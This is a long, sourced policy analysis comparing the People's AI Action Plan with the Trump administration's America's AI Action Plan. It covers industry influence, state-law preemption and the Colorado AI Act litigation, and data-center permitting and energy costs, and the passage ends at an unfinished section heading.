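# The People's AI Action Plan and the Trump administration's America's AI Action Plan compared

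## What are the two documents, and who wrote them?

The People's AI Action Plan, published in the United States on 22 July 2025, is a short joint statement on artificial intelligence policy from more than 90 labor, consumer, civil rights, environmental and technology groups. "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", published the next day, is the Trump administration's 28-page program for AI, with recommended actions for federal agencies. The administration wants American companies to build and deploy AI faster and to stay ahead of Chinese companies. The groups behind the People's plan want the interests of workers and families to come before the profits of those American companies.

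The People's AI Action Plan states its aims in a few sentences, while America's AI Action Plan lists tasks for named parts of the government.

### From the January order to the July launch

President Trump ordered the official plan in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies; it cannot override a statute, and a later president can revoke it. Trump's order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan for doing so (Federal Register, 2025). Trump also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, which he had revoked three days earlier. Agencies were to suspend or rescind any of those actions that hindered the new policy.

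The government asked outsiders for their views only after that. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February, invited anyone interested to send up to 15 pages by 15 March, on subjects from chips and energy to privacy, safety standards and export controls. The notice already said that one purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. Commenters had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the replies, posted 10,068 of them under the title *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

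The coalition launched its statement before the official plan was public. The release from the AI Now Institute, a research organization that helped lead the effort, refers to an agenda that "will be announced over the coming days". AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* reports that Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, predicted on a call with reporters that day that the plan would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". Sarah Myers West, the other co-executive director, later said in an interview on the institute's site that the groups had gone by "the tea leaves". The statement therefore responds to the January order and to the coalition's guesses about the plan, not to particular actions in the official text.

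On 23 July the White House released America's AI Action Plan, and Trump signed three executive orders with it. The government's page, *AI Action Plan*, lists them as "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" and "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". *AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the plan is advisory. The orders, however, bind federal agencies within the limits of presidential power.

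### A work plan and a statement of aims

The official plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar is divided into topics, and each topic has a paragraph or two of argument followed by a list of recommended actions. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) counts more than 90 actions in all. Many have a lead agency. In the archive copy of the full text, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Department of Labor is to set up a research hub on AI and employment, and the Department of Commerce is to gather proposals for AI exports. Other actions, such as a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, are not assigned to anyone.

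The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* sets no budgets or completion dates. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, wrote in a Hyperdimensional piece of the same title that it was limited to steps agencies could take in the next one to three years with the money and legal powers they already had. It therefore excludes anything that needs a new law from Congress.

The People's AI Action Plan aims for public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all. Its signatories say Americans need, among other things, stable jobs, safe online spaces for children, affordable clean energy, and relief from technology monopolies.

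The signatories include unions such as the Service Employees International Union, the teachers' union AFT and the Writers Guild of America East. The consumer groups Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America also signed, as did the civil rights groups Color Of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Other signatories include Friends of the Earth, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and a local organization, Memphis Community Against Pollution. The technology policy groups include the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

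Sources differ on how many groups signed the People's AI Action Plan. On 22 July, the launch release and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) both gave more than 90, but the list under the release has 88 names. It omits National Nurses United, whose president the release quotes, and the Open Technology Institute, which announced its signature that day in New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025). Adding these two brings the total to exactly 90. The next day, Jones's Semafor article *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda* (2025) gave more than 80, which fits the incomplete list. Myers West's undated interview gives "over 100", and Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *People's AI Action Plan*, last changed in March 2026, gives more than 130. These higher figures probably include groups that joined after the launch.

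### Where the coalition keeps its detail

Jones also observed, correctly, that the six-sentence statement offers no specific policy guidance. It contains no reference to a bill, an agency or a date. By contrast, the same article reported that Third Way, a center-left think tank outside the coalition, published its own agenda that day with specific proposals, such as federal land for data centers and measures to attract foreign AI specialists.

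The coalition answered in its launch release that the "concrete pathways" would be found in the endorsing organizations' work and would differ by field. EPIC said more bluntly, in a post that Common Dreams (2025) quoted, that all of the 90-odd groups had concrete, actionable ideas.

Members' own pages partly support this. The Open Technology Institute signed after its parent organization, New America, had filed formal comments in the government's process. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, says in *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* that it is a contributor, and it lists access to reliable news and economic fairness alongside clean air and safe water. Other members spoke at the launch without offering a text. In Public Citizen's copy of the release, *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, the group's J.B. Branch calls for rules and accountability,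 the president of National Nurses United objects to untested AI in patient care, and the director of the Memphis group objects to the environmental damage from data centers. These comments are weaker evidence of a policy than a bill or a regulatory filing would be.

The answer is fair, but its drawback is that one signatory's proposals don't bind the others. Friends of the Earth, for example, is not committed to what the nurses want from hospital software, and a demand in one group's report can't be attributed to the coalition.

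This limits what a comparison with the official plan can show. On any given point, the two documents may clash, agree, or not be comparable because at least one of them does not address it. They clash if their demands are incompatible, so that no government could meet both, and they agree if they make the same demand, whatever the reasons behind it. The coalition statement has nothing on export controls for chips, for instance, and the official plan has nothing on curbing technology monopolies at home. Such gaps are not evidence of opposition, and they are bound to be common with a coalition text this short. Many of the sharper conflicts are between the official plan and a document or remark from a single coalition member.

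### Did industry write the official plan?

In its statement, the coalition warns against letting "Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists write the rules for AI". Myers West and Kak went further in the launch release, calling the White House plan "written by Big Tech interests" before they had seen it. Their charge was a prediction that can now be checked against the published text.

*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists the plan's named authors as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, also serving as national security adviser. The launch release describes the plan's writers as technology leaders with deep connections to Silicon Valley, venture capital and the defense industry. That description fits Sacks, a venture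 capitalist, and Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, much better than Rubio, a former senator. An earlier version of Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Ball as the primary staff drafter. Ball's own post credits agencies across the government with improving the text and calls the public comments "essential", as an insider would be expected to do.

The charge is literally wrong, because federal officials wrote the plan. They may still have written what companies asked for, and comparing the plan with the public comments is a partial test of that.

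The number of comments from each group doesn't help much on its own. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all the comments. They discarded 485 as unserious or too vague and attributed 16 to the largest technology companies, 249 to smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 to "civil society". But that last category includes trade associations and large companies outside technology as well as private individuals. The White House also surely gave more attention to a 12-page filing from Google than to a paragraph from a private citizen.

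It is more useful to compare the companies' requests with the text of the administration's plan. The main sources are two March 2025 submissions, OpenAI's (2025) and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025). Carvão and colleagues quote the relevant passages for Meta and Anthropic. Three terms need explaining first. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. A categorical exclusion exempts a class of actions that normally have no significant effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

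| Request | Who made it | What the official plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA categorical exclusions for AI infrastructure | OpenAI | New exclusions for data-center projects |
| Faster permits and a stronger grid | OpenAI, Google | Both |
| Government promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | A Commerce Department program for export packages |
| Voluntary federal testing of advanced models | OpenAI, Google | CAISI evaluations in partnership with developers |
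| Checks on foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | CAISI evaluations of adversaries' systems |
| Support for openly released models | Meta | A section of supporting measures |
| Federal law to displace state AI rules | OpenAI, Google | No such law; possible limits on federal funds for some states |
| Limits on developers' legal liability | OpenAI, Google | No liability shield; a review of Federal Trade Commission cases |
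| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Google | Nothing |
| Mandatory security tests for powerful models | Anthropic | No mandate |

OpenAI and Google got most of what they wanted that agencies could deliver without Congress. Several of their unmet requests need Congress to act, and OpenAI acknowledged this about displacing state law in a footnote. The lack of a copyright provision is harder to explain that way. IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, while OpenAI and Google wanted assurance that they could use it. Trump broadly sided with the companies in his launch speech, but the plan doesn't mention copyright.

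Some of the plan came from neither OpenAI nor Google. By IAPP's reading, only a few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority in their comments, but the administration put it near the top. The two companies differed on export controls. OpenAI had suggested extending them to components used in making advanced AI chips, while Google had stressed the risk that controls would handicap American firms. The plan includes new controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

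A match between a request and the plan's text doesn't prove that the request influenced the plan. Trump had begun to loosen NEPA rules before the plan appeared, and many commenters outside the technology industry also wanted more energy infrastructure and AI training for workers. The industry also had no single position to copy, since the biggest AI companies did not all want the same things, as Meyer (2025) noted in March in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Carvão and colleagues described Anthropic as the exception in an industry that mostly did not address safety. After the plan's launch, Anthropic was still asking for strict export controls and transparency standards, according to Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025).

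*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments, gives little support to the theory that companies win over officials by supplying the facts. Businesses cited less evidence of every type than all other groups except individuals whose comments contained little information. Civil society organizations cited each type at two to three times the business rate. The study does find some risk in a small set of organizations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence. It covers only written comments, and companies that can meet with the drafters have little need to cite evidence in writing.

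The White House collected praise for the administration's plan in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), including from the chip designer Arm, the chief executive of the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby of large employers. OpenAI (2025) told OSTP in a filing that October that it was pleased with the plan.

AI Now's charge is therefore stronger as a claim about whose requests the plan met than about who wrote it. The officials and the companies wanted many of the same things beforehand, and it is impossible to tell from the comments how much the lobbying added. But the first proposal in OpenAI's submission, relief from state AI laws, went beyond what the White House could grant without Congress.

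## Who should regulate AI, and how strictly?

Federal law can override state law (preemption), but this normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation issued under one. The Senate had just rejected such an act for AI when the official plan came out in July 2025. The plan therefore directs agencies to use grants and reviews to put pressure on state laws, and to cut back federal rules directly.

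### The five deregulatory actions

In AGORA's copy of America's AI Action Plan, the passage on red tape calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", at either the federal or state level, and then lists five recommended actions.

America's AI Action Plan called for OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and then take the answers to the agencies concerned. OSTP published this request for information in September 2025, and OpenAI's October filing was a reply to it. The request doesn't change any rules by itself. It covers only rules that hinder AI, so it's likely to draw more answers from regulated companies than from the people those rules protect.

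The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, was to work with every agency to "identify, revise, or repeal" regulations, memoranda, agreements between agencies and other measures that unnecessarily hinder AI. An agency can withdraw guidance quickly. To repeal a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. It can't drop a duty that Congress wrote into a statute.

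**Limits on state funding.** OMB also got the most disputed task, which was to have agencies consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI-related funds, meaning money they have some choice in awarding. Agencies were to limit the money if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award".

America's AI Action Plan called for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. That statute covers communication by wire and radio, so the FCC would have a hard time showing that a state rule on hiring software, for example, interferes with its regulation of networks.

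The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. America's AI Action Plan calls for a review of all the agency's investigations from the Biden years, and all its final orders, for anything that unduly burdens AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan in setting aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

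The administration qualified its funding threat by saying that states should stay free to pass "prudent laws" that don't hold innovation back too much. As written, the plan is milder than a ban on state AI laws. But it doesn't define "prudent", and the officials who award the money would also judge the states' laws.

### What the coalition's members want instead

The coalition statement does not address whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Members' views on that question appear in the rest of the launch release and in their own publications.

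The release relies heavily on the defeat of the moratorium, a 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House passed it in May as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. In the release, the AI Now Institute attributes the defeat to a public outcry. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a signatory, interpreted the vote as a public message against handouts to the industry.

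The Senate vote shows that the moratorium had almost no support there by the end, but it is weaker evidence about preemption in general. Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's main supporter in the Senate, voted with the majority after a compromise failed. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. The opposition was still broad. EPIC counts 40 attorneys general and hundreds of legislators, from both parties.

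*Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), which EPIC, also a signatory, published the day the plan came out, describes the plan's funding clause as containing elements of the defeated moratorium. The comparison fits the Senate version well, because Cruz had rewritten the moratorium there as a condition on federal broadband money. It fits the House version less closely. That version would have stopped enforcement in every state, while the plan's clause leaves every state law in force, though states could lose federal funding for keeping some of them.

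The release also goes beyond state powers, demanding that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected "must drive" decisions about where and how institutions use AI, including decisions never to use some technologies. The official plan instead calls for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly deploy and test new tools, and a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry. The release's demand is still only a principle, because it doesn't specify who could veto a technology in a given hospital or school. The closest legal equivalent is a state ban on a particular use, such as Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude deepfakes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing over that ban, according to Truthout.

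The coalition statement calls for relief from tech monopolies. One contributor to the coalition's effort, the Open Markets Institute, worked with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on a 2024 roadmap. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* proposes using competition policy, including merger control and antitrust enforcement, to keep a few companies from dominating AI. This would regulate who controls the technology, whereas Colorado and other states regulate what companies do with it. Mozilla is not on the launch list, so the roadmap is one member's work with an outside partner. The official plan has no counterpart, but its FTC review could affect competition policy because the wording covers every Biden-era investigation, with no exception for antitrust cases.

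### Testing the arguments

Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* summarizes the administration's main argument, which is that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws holds back innovation and that the cost of complying falls hardest on start-ups. EPIC's *Truthout* (2026) reports roughly 1,500 state AI bills in 2026, but adds that the vast majority won't become law.

Laws that differ don't necessarily conflict, either, because a company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, notes that Connecticut's new law, much like Colorado's, puts most duties on the businesses that use AI and requires developers to give them the information they need. Mills expects this structure to become the common model. But Connecticut employers must now disclose in mass-layoff notices whether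 AI or other technology caused the cuts, which no other state requires.

The cost of AI regulation is unclear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The complaint is fair, but the Trump administration's plan has no cost figures in its passage on red tape either.

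At the launch of the People's AI Action Plan, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute predicted that officials would answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?" That complaint about how officials argue doesn't show that they are wrong. Whether competition with China is a good reason to oppose a rule depends on the rule. Strict rules on training the most capable models could slow the companies that compete with Chinese developers, but requiring a bank to tell loan applicants about its software has little to do with that competition. America's AI Action Plan makes a better argument about adoption when it lists a complex regulatory landscape among the reasons sectors such as healthcare are slow to use AI. But the same sentence also lists "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", which is an argument for having some rules.

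The critics' most serious objection to America's AI Action Plan as published is that it contains no federal law to replace the state rules it discourages. If a state repealed its AI law to protect its grants, residents would have to rely on general laws against fraud and discrimination, and would lose any right to know that software had helped decide their case.

America's AI Action Plan also doesn't define "burdensome" or "AI-related" funding. "AI-related" funding could mean research grants for AI, or it could include a highway grant that pays for traffic software. This vagueness may make the threat to withhold funding more effective, since a legislature that can't tell which grants are at risk may drop a bill to be safe.

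Finally, the president may lack the power to set conditions on grants to states. The Supreme Court has let Congress attach such conditions if they are clear and related to the purpose of the money. A president has no general power to add conditions that Congress did not authorize. America's AI Action Plan seems to acknowledge this limit, because it tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". An agency's power to add conditions therefore depends on the statute behind each grant program.

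Not all of the plan's critics belong to the coalition. The ACLU and Consumer Reports, for instance, are not on the launch list.

### Colorado's law and the funding clause

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job or a mortgage. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which broadly means software treating people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait.

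That law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, to apply from 1 January 2027. The two laws differ a good deal, and the law firms' summaries, together with EPIC's, give the main changes:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
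| Impact assessments and risk-management programs | Yes | No |
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a decision | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
| Developer's liability | Shared in full with others at fault | In proportion to fault, and only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) covers the first change, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* covers the other three. The remaining provisions mostly concern documentation, transparency and consumer rights. For the first three years, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools and doesn't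 let individuals sue.

Suppose the Department of Labor has a discretionary grant for software that matches unemployed people in Colorado with jobs. To limit it under the plan's clause, officials would have to decide that the grant is AI-related and that Colorado's rules might make it less effective. Under the 2024 law, they could have argued that some of the money might go to impact assessments, but under the 2026 law they could point only to notices, paperwork and consumer rights. Neither law would hinder a grant for university research on chip design, so the clause would give no reason to cut it.

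So the clause is fairly narrow if officials read it literally. Five months later Trump went further.

### Executive Order 14365 and the courts

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. This threat is much broader than the plan's clause, which required some link between the rule and the award. A rule on hiring software, for example, has little bearing on whether a rural county gets broadband. The White House said it would spare state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Colorado would argue that its law protects consumers, but Axios notes that it was the only state law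 the order singled out.

The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. On 9 April, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI law. The department asked to intervene on 24 April, the first time it had done so against a state AI law.

The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states may treat different groups of people (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). It objected to the 2024 law's exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Relying on equal protection rather than preemption was sensible, since no federal AI statute existed for the Colorado law to conflict with. But a win on that ground would not carry over easily to state laws on, say, safety reports or chatbots.

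The court let the Justice Department join xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge rules on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. LawFuel reports that the enforcement stay also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules to file its motion for the injunction, and the stay lasts until 14 days after the ruling. The replacement law could therefore take effect on 1 January with enforcement still on hold.

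Federal pressure probably sped up a change that Colorado was already making. LexBlog attributes the final two-week rush to pass the replacement partly to that pressure and partly to the old law's 30 June start date. But the governor's working group had published its draft on 17 March, before xAI sued, and its consultation, which took about six months, must have begun before the December order. Polis had also publicly supported the moratorium.

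In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC (2026) argues that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward ideological aims may be deceiving them, which federal law prohibits. If a state law pushes companies into such steering, the FTC argues, federal law overrides it where the two conflict.

Colorado is again the main example. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is concerned that even the revised law might make developers liable for discrimination by their customers, and that developers would distort their systems' output to avoid liability. The new limits on developers' liability weaken that claim. The firm raises a simpler objection, which is that a company could follow the state law and deceive no one by telling its users so. The FTC could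 reply that changes to a system's output are hard to disclose fully.

In February, Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, warned that the agency had little power to preempt state AI laws. When the FTC released its proposal to do so, Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found that even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted the proposal would work. The FTC also took more than 200 days to release it, though the December order had given it 90 (Moriarty, 2026).

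### Congress and the states in 2026

The administration still needed Congress, and in March 2026 it released a national policy framework urging lawmakers to preempt state AI laws that conflict with its approach and to pass laws on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports praise from the technology industry and venture capitalists, and criticism from lawmakers in states with leading AI laws. The framework puts the administration in conflict with both Republican and Democratic states. It partly answers the objection that no federal rules would replace the state ones, but only on the subjects it covers.

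Three proposals in Congress followed:

- In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fortune reported withering criticism from key members of both parties.
- In July, Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for the most advanced models, including independent audits and incident reporting.
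- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The 2025 moratorium would have taken power from the states without adding federal rules. The July and September proposals combine national uniformity with real duties for developers, and so move considerably toward the critics' position. But they focus on the most advanced models or on safety, and a Colorado job applicant rejected by software would not learn why from an audit of a frontier model. In early October, Mills wrote that there was still no federal AI law.

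States have meanwhile gone ahead with their own laws. Connecticut's began to apply on 1 October, and employers there can no longer defend a discrimination claim by pointing to an automated system. Colorado held a public hearing on the rules for its new law on 26 October, and both sides sought to influence them. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that is not on the launch list, asked for stronger rules. The Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office has kept the January date but says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

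## Who gains and who pays when government backs data centers and AI exports?

Data centers need land, electricity, cooling water and permits, and the federal government can help with some of these. Two of the three orders Trump signed on 23 July 2025 support the AI industry. Executive Order 14318 aims to get large data centers built faster, and Executive Order 14320 aims to sell more American AI abroad. On data centers, the administration and members of the coalition disagree mostly about who ends up paying.

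### How the data-center order works

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. One hundred megawatts is roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. The order also covers the things such a facility depends on, including power lines, gas pipelines, substations and chips, and the factories that make them. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar.

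A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

An AI data center always meets the load condition, because one with a smaller load doesn't count as a data center project. The other three conditions matter mainly for suppliers, such as a transformer factory. The order has no criteria for designation, so the secretaries have a lot of freedom in what they designate.

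The Commerce Department is to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could mean loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy a project's output. Trump did not specify an amount, and the support depends on funding from Congress.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency normally writes a short environmental assessment of a major federal action, or a full impact statement if the effects are likely to be significant. A categorical exclusion lets it skip both. Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers, and told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, to coordinate new ones. Officials can also place a project under FAST-41, a process created by a 2015 law that gives large projects a public timetable for permits.

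Other provisions could change the pollution rules themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to write or modify regulations under the main air, water, toxic-substance and contaminated-site laws to speed up permits. The Army is to consider a nationwide permit for data-center work that affects rivers and wetlands. In the official plan, the administration said any such permit should cover sites the size of a modern AI data center and let builders start without notifying the government. Agencies would hold a single endangered-species consultation to cover the next ten years of common construction work.

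The Interior and Energy departments are to offer federal land for these projects, and the Defense Department can lease out land on military bases.

Suppose a company plans a 150-megawatt AI data center that will cost $2 billion, and gets an $800 million federal loan. The project qualifies under the order on both size and spending. Officials presume that federal aid below 50% of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control. Aid without that control is not a "major Federal action", so this loan, at 40%, would not trigger a NEPA review. If the loan were $1.1 billion, or 55%, the presumption would not apply, and officials would have to examine how much control the loan terms gave the government.

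A project could still need NEPA review if it requires another federal decision. If the builder has to fill a wetland, it may need a Clean Water Act permit, and the agency issuing it may have to review the permit's effects or find an exclusion that applies. A lease of federal land raises the same issue. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, notes in its summary that the presumptive exemption doesn't apply if an agency has significant control over the project. The 50% threshold also comes from the president rather than Congress, so a court could decline to follow it.

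### Air, water and Memphis

The coalition statement does not mention data centers, but it says that an "unrestrained and unaccountable" roll-out of AI affects the air people breathe and the water they drink. At the launch, one member, KeShaun Pearson, the director of Memphis Community Against Pollution, attacked data centers directly, saying in the AI Now Institute's release that progress should not hinge on "the continued extraction of life from historically oppressed communities".

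Pearson did not name a company, but xAI, the company suing Colorado, runs one of the largest AI data centers in the world in southwest Memphis. It has used gas turbines to power the site, which is near mostly Black neighborhoods with a long history of industrial pollution.

NEPA would have done little about the turbines' exhaust, because Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA and air permits usually come from state or local agencies. For residents like Pearson, the instruction that EPA rework its air rules is probably the more important part of the order.

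Two other members criticized the official plan on the day it came out. Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* accuses the administration of dismantling environmental protections and fast-tracking permits for "energy-intensive data centers". EPIC objected that the plan ignored well-documented harms to people and the environment. "Dismantles" was too strong in July 2025, since EPA had not yet proposed the rule changes and exclusions are supposed to cover only actions that normally do little harm. But the complaint reflects a real problem, because when an agency skips the study, residents lose a chance to learn whether a particular project would do more harm than usual.

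The coalition's texts are less clear about local consent. In its release, the coalition demands that the most affected communities drive decisions about where and how institutions use AI systems. Extending that demand to where companies put data centers seems natural, but the coalition did not do so explicitly.

### Two ways to promise affordable power

The administration begins by arguing, in AGORA's copy of the official plan, that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and that the permitting system makes it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure fast enough. On this view, slow reviews also do harm, because data centers will either go elsewhere or compete with households for existing power.

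The official plan promises "a reliable and affordable power grid for all Americans". The coalition wants energy that is clean and safe as well as reliable and affordable. The administration would keep existing power plants from closing too early, get more out of existing power lines, and connect "dispatchable" sources first, meaning plants that can produce power on demand. It also favors geothermal and nuclear energy, and suggests using backup generators when demand peaks. Many of these generators burn diesel, so using them to prevent a regional blackout could worsen the air around a data center.

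The coalition statement has no energy program of its own, and some of the administration's ideas would suit the coalition's aims. For instance, asking large power users to cut consumption when the grid is under strain is cheap and clean.

Who pays for new power supply depends largely on the rates that state regulators approve, which neither document discusses. A large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the network, but it can also raise them if the utility builds plants and lines for the data center and spreads the cost over all its customers. The risk is greater if the data center then uses less power than forecast or closes early.

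By March 2026 the administration had accepted part of the complaint. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and xAI signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to supply or pay for the energy their AI projects need and to pay for the grid upgrades those projects require. Trump said the companies needed the "PR help". The pledge is voluntary, so households can't enforce it if their bills still rise.

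### What agencies did with the order

Agencies adopted 195 categorical exclusions between the start of the administration and June 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). That number covers exclusions of every kind. For example, the Department of Energy's *Department of the Air Force Notice of Adoption of Multiple DOE CXs* (2026) lists 16 that the Air Force adopted from the Energy Department in February, including ones for training exercises, radio towers and stormwater control.

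Two other exclusions are more relevant. The Department of Energy's *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors (February 2026)* (2026) covers reactors from siting to decommissioning, and companies may want such reactors to power data centers. In July the department adopted a US Coast Guard exclusion for new construction. The Department of Energy's *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026) requires that the site already be developed or disturbed, and that the building largely comply with local zoning, bring little extra traffic and match the scale of its neighbors. The 150-megawatt data center in the example might qualify beside an existing industrial complex, but it would not qualify on farmland.

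The procedure for adopting exclusions may matter more than any of these. In guidance from April 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality (2026) told agencies to consider "in all instances" whether an exclusion applies before beginning a fuller review. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, the council also discourages agencies from asking for public comment when they adopt another agency's exclusion. An agency may keep using a borrowed exclusion after the original agency has dropped it, as long as the reasoning still holds. The guidance speeds up the process but gives residents less chance to object, which is close to the opposite of what the coalition asked for in its release.

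Data center projects on federal land have moved more slowly. The Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A year later, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) named an engineering contractor, Amentum, as the partner for Savannah River. Amentum is to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. The agency cites the ratepayer pledge and says the design should avoid shifting costs to other customers. That is plausible if Amentum builds the whole project, since the site would produce more power than the data center needs. People living nearby would still have a large gas plant until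 the nuclear generation was ready. At the time of the selection, Amentum had no final lease and the project still needed permits.

### Voters and city councils

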